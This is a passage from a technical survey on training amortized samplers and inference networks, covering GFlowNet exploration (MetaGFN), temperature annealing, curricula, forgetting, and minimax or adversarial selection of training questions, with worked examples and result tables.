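Local search makes small improvements much easier to find. If a better object differs only in the last three of ten choices, and the policy is uniform over four actions there, rebuilding those three steps succeeds on average once in 64 attempts. But if the first choice is wrong, the search must undo the whole trajectory and start from scratch. It can also get stuck when every route to a better object passes through worse ones, because it discards them. Niu and colleagues saw reduced diversity when they added local search, which fits this pattern.

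### Metadynamics

Phillips and Cipcigan study continuous spaces, such as the angles between parts of a molecule. Their method, MetaGFN, adapts metadynamics, a technique that chemists use to push simulated molecules out of stable shapes. It treats the reward density r(x) as a landscape with height

V(x) = −(1/β) log r(x)

so that high rewards become valleys, whose depth depends on the constant β. A simulated particle tends to roll downhill but also moves randomly. At regular intervals, the algorithm adds a small bump to the landscape at the particle's position. The bumps gradually fill the valley until the particle escapes and finds another one.

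Ordinary metadynamics needs the slope of the landscape, which is unavailable when researchers can only compute the reward at individual points. MetaGFN keeps two running records, smoothed over nearby positions, of how often the particle has visited each region and the total reward it found there. It divides the total reward by the number of visits to estimate the local reward, and uses that to estimate the slope.

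The particle supplies finished objects, and the backward policy turns them into complete trajectories. MetaGFN stores the objects in a replay buffer and generates new trajectories each time it reuses them, because this worked better than storing the original trajectories. Of every ten training batches, one comes from the particle, four from the buffer and five from the current policy.

The bumps and records cover a few chosen coordinates, called collective variables. Phillips and Cipcigan prove that the estimated landscape eventually becomes correct along these coordinates if the coordinates have a bounded range and some technical conditions hold. The memory needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the method suits problems where a few coordinates describe the important differences.

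MetaGFN had the lowest L1 distance in 12 of 15 experiments, which covered five environments and three losses, and added less than 5 percent to computing time. The other methods were on-policy training, Thompson sampling, local search, fading noise and nested sampling, a Markov chain method that collects samples before training. On a line with several peaks near the start and one far away, only MetaGFN consistently sampled the distant peak. Its accuracy generally fell as the grids went from two to four dimensions, as did that of the other methods.

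The test used alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with six stable shapes that can be told apart by two angles. These are the numbers of runs, out of ten, in which the network trained with the trajectory balance loss sampled each shape.

| Shape, from lowest to highest energy | On-policy | MetaGFN |
|---|---|---|
| P∥ | 10 | 8 |
| αR | 10 | 9 |
| C5 | 10 | 8 |
| α′ | 5 | 9 |
| αL | 0 | 8 |
| αD | 0 | 0 |

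MetaGFN sampled the rare αL shape in eight runs, while on-policy training never did. However, MetaGFN's average distance from the target was slightly higher, partly because one run failed to converge. With the other two losses, MetaGFN sampled αL in only one of twenty runs.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Rankings of exploration methods vary between papers. Thompson sampling was the best method in the experiments by Rector-Brooks and colleagues, but a later version of it usually did worse than MetaGFN. In each paper, the researchers also had more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compared it with.

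*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) comes closer to comparing methods at equal computation. It also proposes a method, negative reinforce dynamics (NRD), which uses a single policy and adds a term to the usual update. This term makes a sampled trajectory more likely if its current probability is too low. All methods in the comparison also used uniform mixing.

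On four grid problems, every method had the same number of policy updates, so methods with a second policy ran for half as many iterations. NRD had the lowest average distance from the target on all four. On a target made of two rings, its estimated total variation distance was 0.110, compared with 0.639 for uniform mixing alone.

The next table gives results for peptides (short chains of amino acids) and three other tasks. The peptide column counts distinct sequences that a classifier rated at least 95 percent likely to be active against bacteria or fungi. The other columns give the average log reward of the best 200 distinct objects seen in training.

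| Method | Peptides found | Bags of 12 items | Knapsack | Sequences of 32 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing alone | 111 | 5.468 | 3.219 | 39.640 |
| Novelty bonus (SA-GFN) | 81 | 5.395 | 3.137 | 39.626 |
| High-loss teacher | 218 | 5.455 | 3.191 | 39.865 |
| ACE | 2,674 | 5.260 | 3.235 | 42.011 |
| NRD | 11,637 | 5.459 | 3.375 | 40.751 |

No method was best on every task, and uniform mixing alone was good enough for the bags. Each method had only four runs, and results varied widely. On peptides, ACE found more than NRD in one of the four runs.

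On the peptide task, the methods also made equal numbers of updates but trained on different numbers of trajectories, about 12.3 million for NRD and 6.1 million for ACE. This matters if scoring an object takes a lot of resources. However, NRD found more than four times as many peptides as ACE, so the extra trajectories probably don't explain the whole difference in peptides found. On the other three tasks, every method ran for the same number of iterations, so those with a second policy made twice as many updates.

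*Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) includes local search and a high-loss teacher in its comparison and gives every method the same number of training samples. But in the molecule experiments, its own method also scored 100 objects per round beyond the 400 used for training. The best measure of compute depends on the problem. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) considers cases where rewards take little compute and running the policy takes the most, and notes that many exploration strategies need numerous policy evaluations per sample. None of these comparisons covers Thompson sampling, epistemic networks and metadynamics together, so there is little basis for ranking all the methods.

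### Finding modes and sampling them correctly

Most of the test problems are grids, bit sequences or molecules whose modes the researchers already know or can recognize from a score. This lets them count the modes a method misses. On a new problem, nobody knows how many modes there are, so a network that stops finding new ones may have found them all or may be stuck.

Finding modes is also different from giving them the right probabilities. Suppose a posterior gives one explanation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A network that produces each half the time has found both modes, but its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.4. A network that always produces the first has missed a mode, but its distance is 0.1. The first network might still be more useful for generating ideas, even though its probabilities are less accurate.

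The bit-sequence task is an extreme case because, under Rector-Brooks and colleagues' formula, the reward for matching a mode exactly is at most 2.7 times the reward for the worst possible sequence. Other sequences are so numerous that a perfect GFlowNet would almost never produce an exact mode unless the experiment also raised the rewards to a high power. Rector-Brooks and colleagues count near misses as discoveries too, but the mode count still measures how well a method searches, and a network could find many modes without learning the target distribution. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) reports up to ten times as many modes after changing the training objective, so a higher mode count need not come from a better choice of trajectories.

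## Curricula and annealing

Exploration methods change which objects a network tries while its target stays fixed. Besides fading out random actions or narrowing a proposal round by round, a designer can change the target or the mix of questions during training. Annealing starts with a flattened version of the target and gradually sharpens it. A curriculum presents easier questions before harder ones.

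### Tempered targets

The usual way to flatten a target is to raise the reward R(x) to a power β between 0 and 1:

p_β(x) = R(x)^β / Z_β

where Z_β is the sum of R(x)^β over all objects. Physicists call 1/β the temperature, because heat flattens the distribution of a molecule's shapes in the same way.

If one state's reward is lower than another's by a factor of e^10 (about 22,000), its relative weight is e^(−10β). The table also shows how tempering affects the sprinkler example, where the posterior comes from the four products of prior and likelihood.

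| β | Relative weight of the poorer state | Probability of sprinkler, given wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | 0.17 |

The poorer state matters if it lies between two good regions. At β = 1, a network that has found one region almost never visits the states that lead to the other, whereas at β = 0.1 it visits them often. But only β = 1 gives the correct posterior, so a schedule that ends below or above it leaves the network with the wrong one.

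Tempering also changes how much probability each region has. *Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* (Akhound-Sadegh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "mass teleportation". Suppose a narrow region has one object with reward 900, and a broad region has 1,000 objects with reward 0.1 each. The narrow region has 90 percent of the probability at β = 1, but 9 percent at β = 0.5 and 0.25 percent at β = 0.1. A thousand samples at β = 0.1 would have an 8 percent chance of missing it. Training that starts at a very high temperature can therefore miss the region that has most of the probability at β = 1.

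### Raising β in steps

The simplest algorithm trains a network at a low β, then repeatedly raises β a little and continues training from the current parameters until β reaches 1. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (2025) does this with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms random noise into samples and can compute their density. At β = 0, the flow's target is the prior, which is simple enough for an untrained network to learn.

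Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, studied how fast the temperature can fall. Their 512-dimensional target had two modes six standard deviations apart, with 80 and 20 percent of the probability. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to it by minimizing the reverse divergence. With β fixed at 1, both components settled on the same mode. Starting with components wide enough to cover both modes didn't help, even when the researchers kept them that wide throughout training. When the temperature instead started at 90 and fell gradually to 1, each component settled on a different mode.

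The schedule was

β(t) = β_i^(1 − t/t_0)

where β_i is the starting value and t_0 is the time taken to reach 1. The analysis suggests that the temperature must stay above R² for long enough, where R is each mode's distance from the centre (3 in this case, so R² is 9). With t_0 = 25, a start at 90 keeps the temperature above 9 for about 13 time units, while a start at 10 does so for only about 1. A much hotter start requires slower cooling, and therefore more computation, to avoid losing a mode. Fogliani and colleagues found the same trade-off with normalizing flows.

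The annealed mixture found both modes but was still inaccurate, because each component had a fixed weight of 0.5. Its total variation distance from the target was about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a mixture that puts all its probability on the larger mode. The trade-off between starting temperature and cooling time was similar when the weights could change.

Annealing helps less when training already explores well. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) compared training with and without annealing, in which β rose linearly from 0 to 1 during half of the training period. Annealing consistently improved the results, but it helped networks less if they also trained on samples from a Markov chain. This was clearest on a 16 × 16 grid of magnetic spins, where the chain already moved easily between modes.

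### Reweighting samples from one temperature to the next

Training with the reverse divergence can still lose modes during cooling, because it uses only the network's own samples. Schopmans and Friederich (2025), in *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators*, use it only at the starting temperature. Their networks learn to sample the shapes of a molecule at 300 K, about room temperature, where a shape with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/(k_B T)) and k_B is a physical constant. They start at 1,200 K, which corresponds to β = 0.25, then repeat these steps:

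1. Draw millions of samples from the network at the current temperature.
2. Weight each sample by its unnormalized probability at the next temperature, divided by the network's density.
3. Resample in proportion to the weights.
4. Train the network on the new samples with the forward divergence.

Nine steps lower the temperature from 1,200 K to 300 K, by about 14 percent each, and a final step retrains the network at 300 K. Equal steps of 100 K would lower it by 8 percent at first but by 25 percent at the end, where successive distributions would overlap too little. Reweighting directly from 1,200 K to 300 K gave very noisy results.

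Schopmans and Friederich compared this method with direct training at 300 K and with flow annealed importance sampling bootstrap (FAB), which uses Markov chain steps to improve the training samples. The error below is the divergence between the true and learned distributions of the molecule's main angles.

| Molecule | Method | Energy evaluations (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipeptide, 22 atoms | Direct training | 256 | 0.0175 |
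| | FAB | 213 | 0.0015 |
| | Annealing | 76 | 0.0020 |
| Tetrapeptide, 42 atoms | Direct training | 256 | 0.300 |
| | FAB | 213 | 0.0069 |
| | Annealing | 76 | 0.0026 |
| Hexapeptide, 62 atoms | Direct training | 256 | 0.541 |
| | FAB | 420 | 0.0209 |
| | Annealing | 308 | 0.0086 |

Direct training lost most of the rarer shapes of the two larger molecules, so annealing improved the final answers. Annealing also needed fewer energy evaluations than FAB on all three molecules, but it did not save time overall. On the dipeptide it took 22 hours, against FAB's 18, because it needed more network training. Needing fewer evaluations would matter more if each one took longer.

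The effective sample size, a common measure of quality, would not have shown that shapes were lost. It estimates how many independent samples from the target would be as useful as the network's weighted samples, but it ignores regions that the network never samples. As a result, on the tetrapeptide it was higher for direct training (75 percent) than for annealing (62 percent).

Increasing the number of cooling steps from 3 to 11 helped only slightly on the dipeptide, raising the effective sample size from 92.3 to 96.1 percent. On the hexapeptide, retraining at each temperature before the next cooling step raised the effective sample size from 7.6 to 15.4 percent. Both changes required more energy evaluations, and each result comes from a single run.

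The right starting temperature depends on the molecule. For each molecule they tested, Schopmans and Friederich found a starting temperature above which none of four runs lost a mode. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) reports that on a different tetrapeptide, the same method lost modes when started at 1,200 K and had to start at 3,000 K.

### Cooling a diffusion model

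PITA, a method from Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, replaces the first stage with short Markov chains run at a high temperature. The chains have to visit every mode, but they need not visit each with the right frequency. PITA trains a diffusion model on their samples, then changes the model's denoising steps to aim for a lower temperature, reweighting and resampling along the way to correct errors. It trains the next model on the resulting samples.

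On a system of 13 particles, PITA's error in the distances between particles was 0.04, compared with at least 1.2 for three other methods. On two peptides, the comparison included a diffusion model trained on ordinary molecular simulations at 300 K. Lower values are better in every column except the last, which gives the amount of computation used.

| Molecule | Method | Error in energies | Error in main angles | Energy evaluations (millions) |
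|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipeptide | PITA | 1.5 | 4.8 | 50 |
| | Trained on simulations | 3.6 | 1.3 | 50 |
| Tripeptide | PITA, before refinement | 86.3 | 8.5 | 50 |
| | PITA, after refinement | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80 |
| | Trained on simulations | 8.7 | 7.3 | 50 |

The refinement was a short molecular simulation at 300 K. It accounts for most of PITA's accuracy on the tripeptide, so these results are weak evidence for annealing alone. PITA also did worse than the simulation-trained model on a measure of the molecule's slow movements (0.27 against 0.11). Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues take this as a sign that PITA had not fully recovered the relative weights of the modes.

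They also tested their own version of Schopmans and Friederich's method, which had an energy error of 83 on the dipeptide. But their version used a different network and described molecules by atomic positions rather than bond lengths and angles, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the original method.

### Temperature as an input

A network can also learn many temperatures at once. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, give a GFlowNet β as an input. They train it with the trajectory balance loss, using R(x)^β as the reward and an estimate of Z that depends on β. Because β is part of the query, training on many values of β doesn't change the correct answer for any of them. A user who wants the posterior can set β = 1.

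The simplest design feeds β into the network's hidden layers. Kim and colleagues instead divide the network's action scores by a learned function of β before converting the scores to probabilities. A high β then concentrates probability on the highest-scoring actions without any change to the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues wanted to find molecules and genetic sequences with high rewards, so they used values of β far above 1. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) describes the trade-off in such searches: a low β may slow progress, but a high one can miss modes and make training unstable. In one test, Kim and colleagues trained their network on values from 10 to 50 and found that its loss remained stable at 5,000, whereas an ordinary GFlowNet trained at 5,000 was extremely unstable.

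They also tested the order of temperatures on a task of building small molecules. Raising β over time for the exploration trajectories found modes more efficiently than drawing β uniformly. Lowering β was fast at first but became much less efficient later. These results concern the speed of search, since the tests counted modes without checking their probabilities.

Schopmans and Friederich found that normalizing flows with temperature as an input were less accurate than flows cooled in steps, despite using more energy evaluations.

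A schedule can also change the training objective without tempering the reward. Chen and colleagues, who reported up to ten times as many modes after changing the objective, first set a parameter α to favour exploration, then anneal it in a second stage. In a molecule-building experiment, the second stage restored the match between rewards and learned probabilities, but it also made the loss oscillate for about 8,000 steps and slightly increased the variation in the number of modes found.

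### Easier questions first

A curriculum for an inference network might begin with small datasets, short sequences, few variables or a simplified simulator. Training can start in the same ways for prior-fitted transformers, which learn from many simulated datasets to predict some of a dataset's values from the others.

A curriculum that uses fewer observations in some training steps may shorten training. The computing time for attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare observations, grows with the square of their number. If attention takes up nearly all of the computing time, a step with 250 observations takes about a sixteenth as long as one with 1,000, and running half of the steps at the smaller size would reduce the total time by about 47 percent. To test whether the curriculum also improves the final answers, a researcher would have to compare it with ordinary training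 given the same computing time, rather than the same number of steps.

Small datasets are not always easy, however. In Ko and Domke's experiments, models with many parameters and few observations were the hard ones.

Changing the number of observations during training doesn't change the correct answers, because the network has access to that number, but simplifying the simulator does. For example, if early simulations leave out measurement errors, the network learns to give the data too much weight. The final stage must therefore use the full simulator for long enough to correct what the network learned from the simplified one, unless the network receives the simulator's complexity as an input.

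Yu offers some theoretical support for starting with short GFlowNet trajectories. One bound on the error along a trajectory of L steps contains the factor (1 + γ)^L, where γ is a positive constant. If γ were 0.1, this factor would be 2.6 for 10 steps and 117 for 50. Another result suggests that the order of trajectories affects the final network and that earlier trajectories typically have less influence. But both are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't show that starting with short trajectories produces a better network.

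### Forgetting earlier questions

If early questions have less influence, the network may lose what it learned from them. In the earlier example, queries A and B have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the network must give both the same answer. Training on A and then only on B leaves it with an answer of 0.1 and an excess loss of 1.76 nats on A. If a tenth of the later questions are still A, the answer is 0.18, and the excess losses are 1.24 nats on A and 0.03 on B. A more flexible network could learn both answers, but training only on B does nothing to preserve its answer to A.

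Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, measured this kind of forgetting. They first trained networks on simulations, then on a series of mostly real datasets, one after another. The datasets were not in order of difficulty, but the changing questions pose the same problem as in a curriculum. Since nobody knows the true parameters behind real data, the later training minimizes

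Var_θ [ log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q_φ(θ | x) ]

For the true posterior, the expression in brackets equals log p(x) for every θ, so its variance is zero. The researcher must be able to compute the prior and the likelihood.

On ten linear regression datasets, this sequential training left the networks less accurate than after simulation alone. This loss of accuracy largely disappeared when Mishra and colleagues kept one sample of 100 observations from each earlier dataset and included it in later training. Another remedy, which penalizes changes to network parameters that mattered for earlier datasets, did only slightly better than simulation alone. Unlike the stored samples, this penalty can also pull the network away from the true posterior.

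Results were similar for air traffic from 15 countries, with stored data from eight of them. But on eight datasets of human response times and one simulated dataset, plain sequential training caused no marked forgetting, and the remedies didn't clearly help. Mishra and colleagues suggest that these datasets were too similar for forgetting to matter. A curriculum that moves from ten observations to a thousand changes the questions much more, so keeping some small datasets in training until the end would be safer.

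## Training on questions chosen for high error

A curriculum usually follows a schedule that the designer sets before training. Another approach is to choose the next questions based on the network's current errors. The aim is to keep error low even on the questions the network handles worst, which matters most when nobody knows what users will ask.

### The minimax objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss under one training query distribution. Minimax training minimizes the largest average loss under any distribution r in an allowed set U:

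min_φ max_{r ∈ U} Σ_c r(c) · ℓ_φ(c)

where ℓ_φ(c) is the network's loss on query c. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimization.

If U contains every distribution, the maximum puts all the weight on the single worst query. In the earlier example, queries A and B have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but must get the same answer. Minimizing the worst excess loss gives an answer of 0.5, with an excess loss of 0.368 nats on both queries. If the designer knows that A makes up at least 80 percent of queries, the answer rises to 0.74 and the worst average excess loss falls to 0.248 nats.

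A common way to restrict the set is to require KL(r ‖ p) ≤ ρ, where p is a reference distribution and ρ is a limit that the designer sets. The worst allowed distribution is then

r(c) ∝ p(c) · exp( η · ℓ_φ(c) )

where a larger ρ gives a larger η. A designer can therefore approximate the inner maximum by reweighting: estimate the loss on each kind of query, update the weights, train for a while and repeat. If there are too many kinds to list, a search algorithm or a second network, called a teacher or adversary, can look for queries with high loss.

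### Why raw loss is a bad guide

Some questions have a high loss even when the answer is perfect.

| Question | True probability | Network's answer | Loss | Loss of a perfect answer | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Rare event | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

With equal starting weights and η = 5, weighting questions by raw loss would put 94 percent of training on the coin, where the network has nothing left to learn. Using excess loss instead would put 59 percent on the rare event, where the network's answer is ten times too high.

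Choosing questions by raw loss can also lead to a worse final model. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with squared error. One quantity is always 0.1, and another is a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both (values that reproduce the published results). Its largest expected loss is 0.29 if it predicts 0.3 and 0.26 if it predicts 0.6, in both cases on the coin, so minimax training on raw loss chooses 0.6. But predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.25 on the constant, compared with 0.04 for 0.3. Relative to the better option for each quantity, the worst excess loss is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3.

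### Estimating the avoidable loss

Computing excess loss requires the loss of a perfect answer, which is usually unknown. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes how Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm estimates it by fitting a separate model to each distribution. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023) estimate these minimum losses during training. Errors in the estimates bias the training gradients, but Zhang, Bai and Tu show that the bias stays under control for convex problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

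Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a teacher designs practice environments. A teacher rewarded for the learner's failures could build mazes with no exit. Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore train two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which approximates the protagonist's regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze because both learners fail it. But it also gets none for a solvable maze that both fail, so it can overlook skills that neither learner has.

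### Adversarial choice of synthetic tables

Tabular foundation models are prior-fitted networks that train on synthetic tables and then make predictions from real ones. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, let an adversary choose the settings of the table generator, such as the share of categorical columns. To prevent it from concentrating on a few settings, they required a minimum entropy, which amounts to using a uniform reference distribution. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*, replaced the uniform reference with one fitted to real tables from the intended field. Training alternates between two stages:

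1. Freeze the network and search 100 generator settings. For each setting, generate 20 tables and estimate how far the network falls short of the best of several standard methods, such as random forests.
2. Weight the settings with the exponential formula above, using the shortfall as the loss, and train the network on new tables from them.

The estimated shortfall is an imperfect measure of how much the network can improve. If none of the standard methods works well on a type of table, the estimate will be low even when the network could improve a lot. The estimate can also be positive when the network can't improve. Peroni and colleagues define the true gap relative to a predictor that is given the generator, but the network is given only the table. For example, suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any flips, the best answer is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693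 nats, while a predictor that is given the bias has an average loss of 0.5 nats. Training can't remove the difference of 0.193 nats. The standard methods aren't given the generator either, but picking the best one for each table in hindsight also gives them an unfair advantage.

Peroni and colleagues tested the fitted reference and the adversary separately on TabPFN V2, an existing tabular model. The first column of scores gives the original model's average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The other columns give the change from that score.

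| Benchmark | Original model | Change, fitted reference only | Change, adversary only | Change, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | 0.9088 | +0.0033 | +0.0021 | +0.0031 |
| TabPertNet | 0.8019 | +0.0074 | +0.0094 | +0.0166 |
| TabArena | 0.8725 | +0.0013 | +0.0018 | +0.0040 |
| Genomics | 0.9675 | +0.0024 | +0.0004 | +0.0038 |
| Healthcare | 0.8915 | +0.0022 | +0.0023 | +0.0036 |
| Engineering | 0.9402 | +0.0001 | −0.0016 | +0.0020 |
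| Pooled | 0.8780 | +0.0039 | +0.0038 | +0.0071 |

The adversary improved the pooled score by only 0.0038, about as much as the fitted reference did. The headline improvement of 10.8 percentage points comes from rescaling scores so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, which magnifies small differences. However, the spread of the rescaled scores on TabPertNet fell from 0.345 to 0.215, so performance became more even across datasets, as one would hope from minimax training.

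Designers can also choose hard tables by hand. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) uses a curriculum to introduce confounding, as well as mismatches between the example rows and the rows to be predicted. With the architecture and computing budget held fixed, the gains were mostly on irregular data. This approach needs no estimate of excess loss, but the designer has to guess which problems will be hard.

### Teacher networks for GFlowNets

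GFlowNets avoid the problem of estimating excess loss, because a perfect sampler has a trajectory balance loss of zero. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, train a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to produce objects on which the main network, the student, has a high loss. For a trajectory τ that ends in x, the student's error is

δ = log[ R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ] − log[ Z · P_F(τ) ]

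A positive δ means the student produces the trajectory too rarely. The teacher's reward is

log R_teacher(x) = E_τ [ log( ε + w · δ² ) ] + α · log R(x)

where w is 20 if δ is positive and 1 otherwise, ε is a small constant, and α controls the preference for objects with high rewards. In the three-object example, the student had zero loss on A and B but a loss of 314 on C, which it almost never produced. With α = 0, C's teacher reward would be about 6,280 and the others' would be ε, so an ideal teacher would produce almost nothing but C. As the student learned C, this reward would shrink and the teacher would move on.

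The student trains on a mixture of its own trajectories, the teacher's and, in some tasks, those from a replay buffer. The next table compares the teacher with other training policies on two grids and two continuous targets. For the continuous targets, it shows how far an upper bound on log Z exceeds the true value. This gap becomes large when the student misses modes.

| Training policy | Modes found, 2-D grid (of 2,601) | Modes found, 4-D grid (of 1,296) | Excess, 25 clusters | Excess, 32-dimensional target |
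|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 734 | 17 | 18.3 | 263 |
| Student with random noise | 673 | 24 | 15.1 | 191 |
| Replay of high-loss objects | 2,055 | 47 | 1.8 | 46 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 247 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The teacher did better than replay, probably because it can generalize to objects not yet sampled. In four biochemical design tasks, adding the teacher to a replay buffer also improved mode discovery.

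Finding more modes didn't always give a better distribution. On the two-dimensional grid, the total L1 distance from the target fell from 1.14 to 0.62. On the four-dimensional grid, it stayed at about 1.70, close to the maximum of 2, although the teacher found 15 times as many modes. In Dall'Antonia and colleagues' later comparison on peptides, a high-loss teacher beat uniform mixing but did much worse than the best method. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in very large spaces the teacher itself may collapse onto a few modes.

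### Getting correct answers to the chosen questions

A GFlowNet's reward function can score any object the teacher proposes. In neural posterior estimation, the simulator provides the answers and can label only the data it generates, so choosing questions by their error can make the answers wrong.

For example, a designer might train more on simulated days with a high loss. Suppose the network already gives the correct probability, 0.35, that the sprinkler was on when the grass is wet. Its loss is 1.04 nats on wet days when the sprinkler was on and 0.44 on other wet days. Weighting each day by its loss would train the network to answer 0.57. The designer should instead give all wet days the same weight, their average excess loss, because weights that depend only on the observed data don't change the correct answer.

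Changing the generator's settings changes the prior the network learns, unless the network receives those settings as inputs. In the earlier example with an even mix of two sprinkler probabilities, 0.2 and 0.5, an adversary that raised the share of days with probability 0.5 to 90 percent would move the learned answer for wet grass from 0.54 to 0.66. Tabular models don't receive the generator's settings, so Peroni and colleagues' adversary shifts the models' prior. The fitted reference limits this shift and makes the starting prior more realistic.

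An adversary can also alter data after simulation, choosing the most damaging change within a distance ε. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) tested training on such data as a defence against small changes that cause large errors. Standard adversarial training keeps the original parameters as the label for the altered data, and the paper shows that the network then learns a different posterior, for a likelihood that includes the adversary's changes. In an extreme case, an adversary that knew whether the sprinkler was on and could freely switch "wet" and "dry" would make the grass useless as evidence, and the network would do best to always answer 0.2, the prior.

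TRADES, another defence, keeps the correct label for the original data and adds a penalty when the network's answer changes too much on the altered data. Gloeckler and colleagues proposed a version that takes less computation. It penalizes the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes, so it doesn't have to generate altered data.

All three defences greatly reduced the effect of attacks on six benchmark tasks, whereas adding random noise to the training data barely helped. With 100,000 simulations, training took an average of 60 seconds without a defence, 250 with the Fisher penalty, 770 with adversarial training and 2,790 with TRADES. The Fisher penalty also made posteriors broader. Moderate penalties reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly, but a very strong one would push every posterior towards the prior.

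If the likelihood is computable, a designer doesn't need labels. Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate the posterior for any invented dataset, and the reverse divergence, which Mittal and colleagues used on data from other sources, doesn't require the true parameters.

### Accuracy, stability and realism

Protecting against the worst case can reduce average accuracy. For a user who nearly always asks A, minimax training would raise the excess loss on A from almost zero to 0.368 nats. A network flexible enough to answer both queries correctly would avoid this trade-off. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes a separate problem, which is that the minimax objective doesn't distinguish between policies with the same worst-case regret, even though they can perform very differently in common environments.

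Training can also become unstable, because the adversary's target moves whenever the network improves. If training always used whichever of A and B had the higher excess loss until the network fitted it, the network's answer would swing between 0.1 and 0.9 and never settle at 0.5. Smaller updates and smoother weights reduce the swings. Kim and colleagues use local search to help the teacher keep up with the student, while Peroni and colleagues eventually add the original network to their standard methods to discourage forgetting. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines a learned teacher with replay of high-regret environments. It proves that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but training may never reach one.

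An unrestricted adversary may also choose training questions that no user would ask. On the engineering benchmark, the adversary without the fitted reference reduced the AUC from 0.9402 to 0.9386, while using both raised it to 0.9422. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that an adversary is more useful when it has to choose realistic tables.

### Questions outside the allowed set

Minimax training offers protection within the allowed set of queries. If a network's excess loss is at most 0.1 nats on every allowed query, its average excess loss is also at most 0.1 nats on any mixture of them, so the designer doesn't need to know the deployment query distribution. But the objective doesn't constrain the loss on queries outside that set. If the adversary's distribution must stay within a divergence of 0.1 nats from the reference, the adversary can raise a query's probability from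 0.1 percent to about 3.7 percent, but it can't raise a probability of zero, however badly the network would answer that query.

Peroni and colleagues' results on foreign-exchange data illustrate this limit. Their generators couldn't produce patterns over time, and the full method did no better than the original model. Enlarging the allowed set with a generator of time-dependent data gave a modest improvement.

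The adversary did improve results on most of the other benchmarks, whose real tables didn't come from the generator either, so the network evidently generalized to some extent. But these tables may have been similar to synthetic ones. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) proposes checking this by summarizing the structure of each task and testing whether real tasks fall close to synthetic ones. A more direct test would be to remove some generator settings from training, as Ko and Domke did with pairings of prior and likelihood, and then compare adversarial and ordinary training on the missing settings.

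## How much of the space of questions training can cover

A network trains on a finite number of questions, however the designer picks them, and for most models these are a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask.

### Counting the queries

With four possible roles for each variable, a model of n yes-or-no variables allows 4^n − 3^n queries, or 37 for the sprinkler example. For n = 100, the total is about 1.6 × 10^60. Training on a billion different queries per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10^33 of them.

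Most of these queries involve dozens of known facts. There are far fewer queries if users supply only a few facts and ask about one variable at a time.

| Known facts, out of 100 variables | Queries about one variable |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | 19,900 |
| At most 3 | 127 million |
| At most 5 | 235 billion |
| Any number | 1.7 × 10^49 |

Ko and Domke used 12.8 million training examples. A training run of that size could include hundreds of copies of every query with at most one known fact, but at most a tenth of the queries with up to three known facts.

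### Queries that never appear

If a query has probability p under the training query distribution, the chance that N draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A query with a probability of one in a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a million draws and a 5 percent chance of being absent from three million. But a network learns very little from one appearance, and a thousand appearances would take about a billion draws.

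How much this matters depends on how many rare queries there are. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. If only one query is rare, the missing mass is at most one in a million. But if a coin flip for each of 20 variables sets the mask, all 1,048,576 masks are equally likely. A million draws leave about 39 percent of them unseen, so the next mask has about a 39 percent chance of being new.

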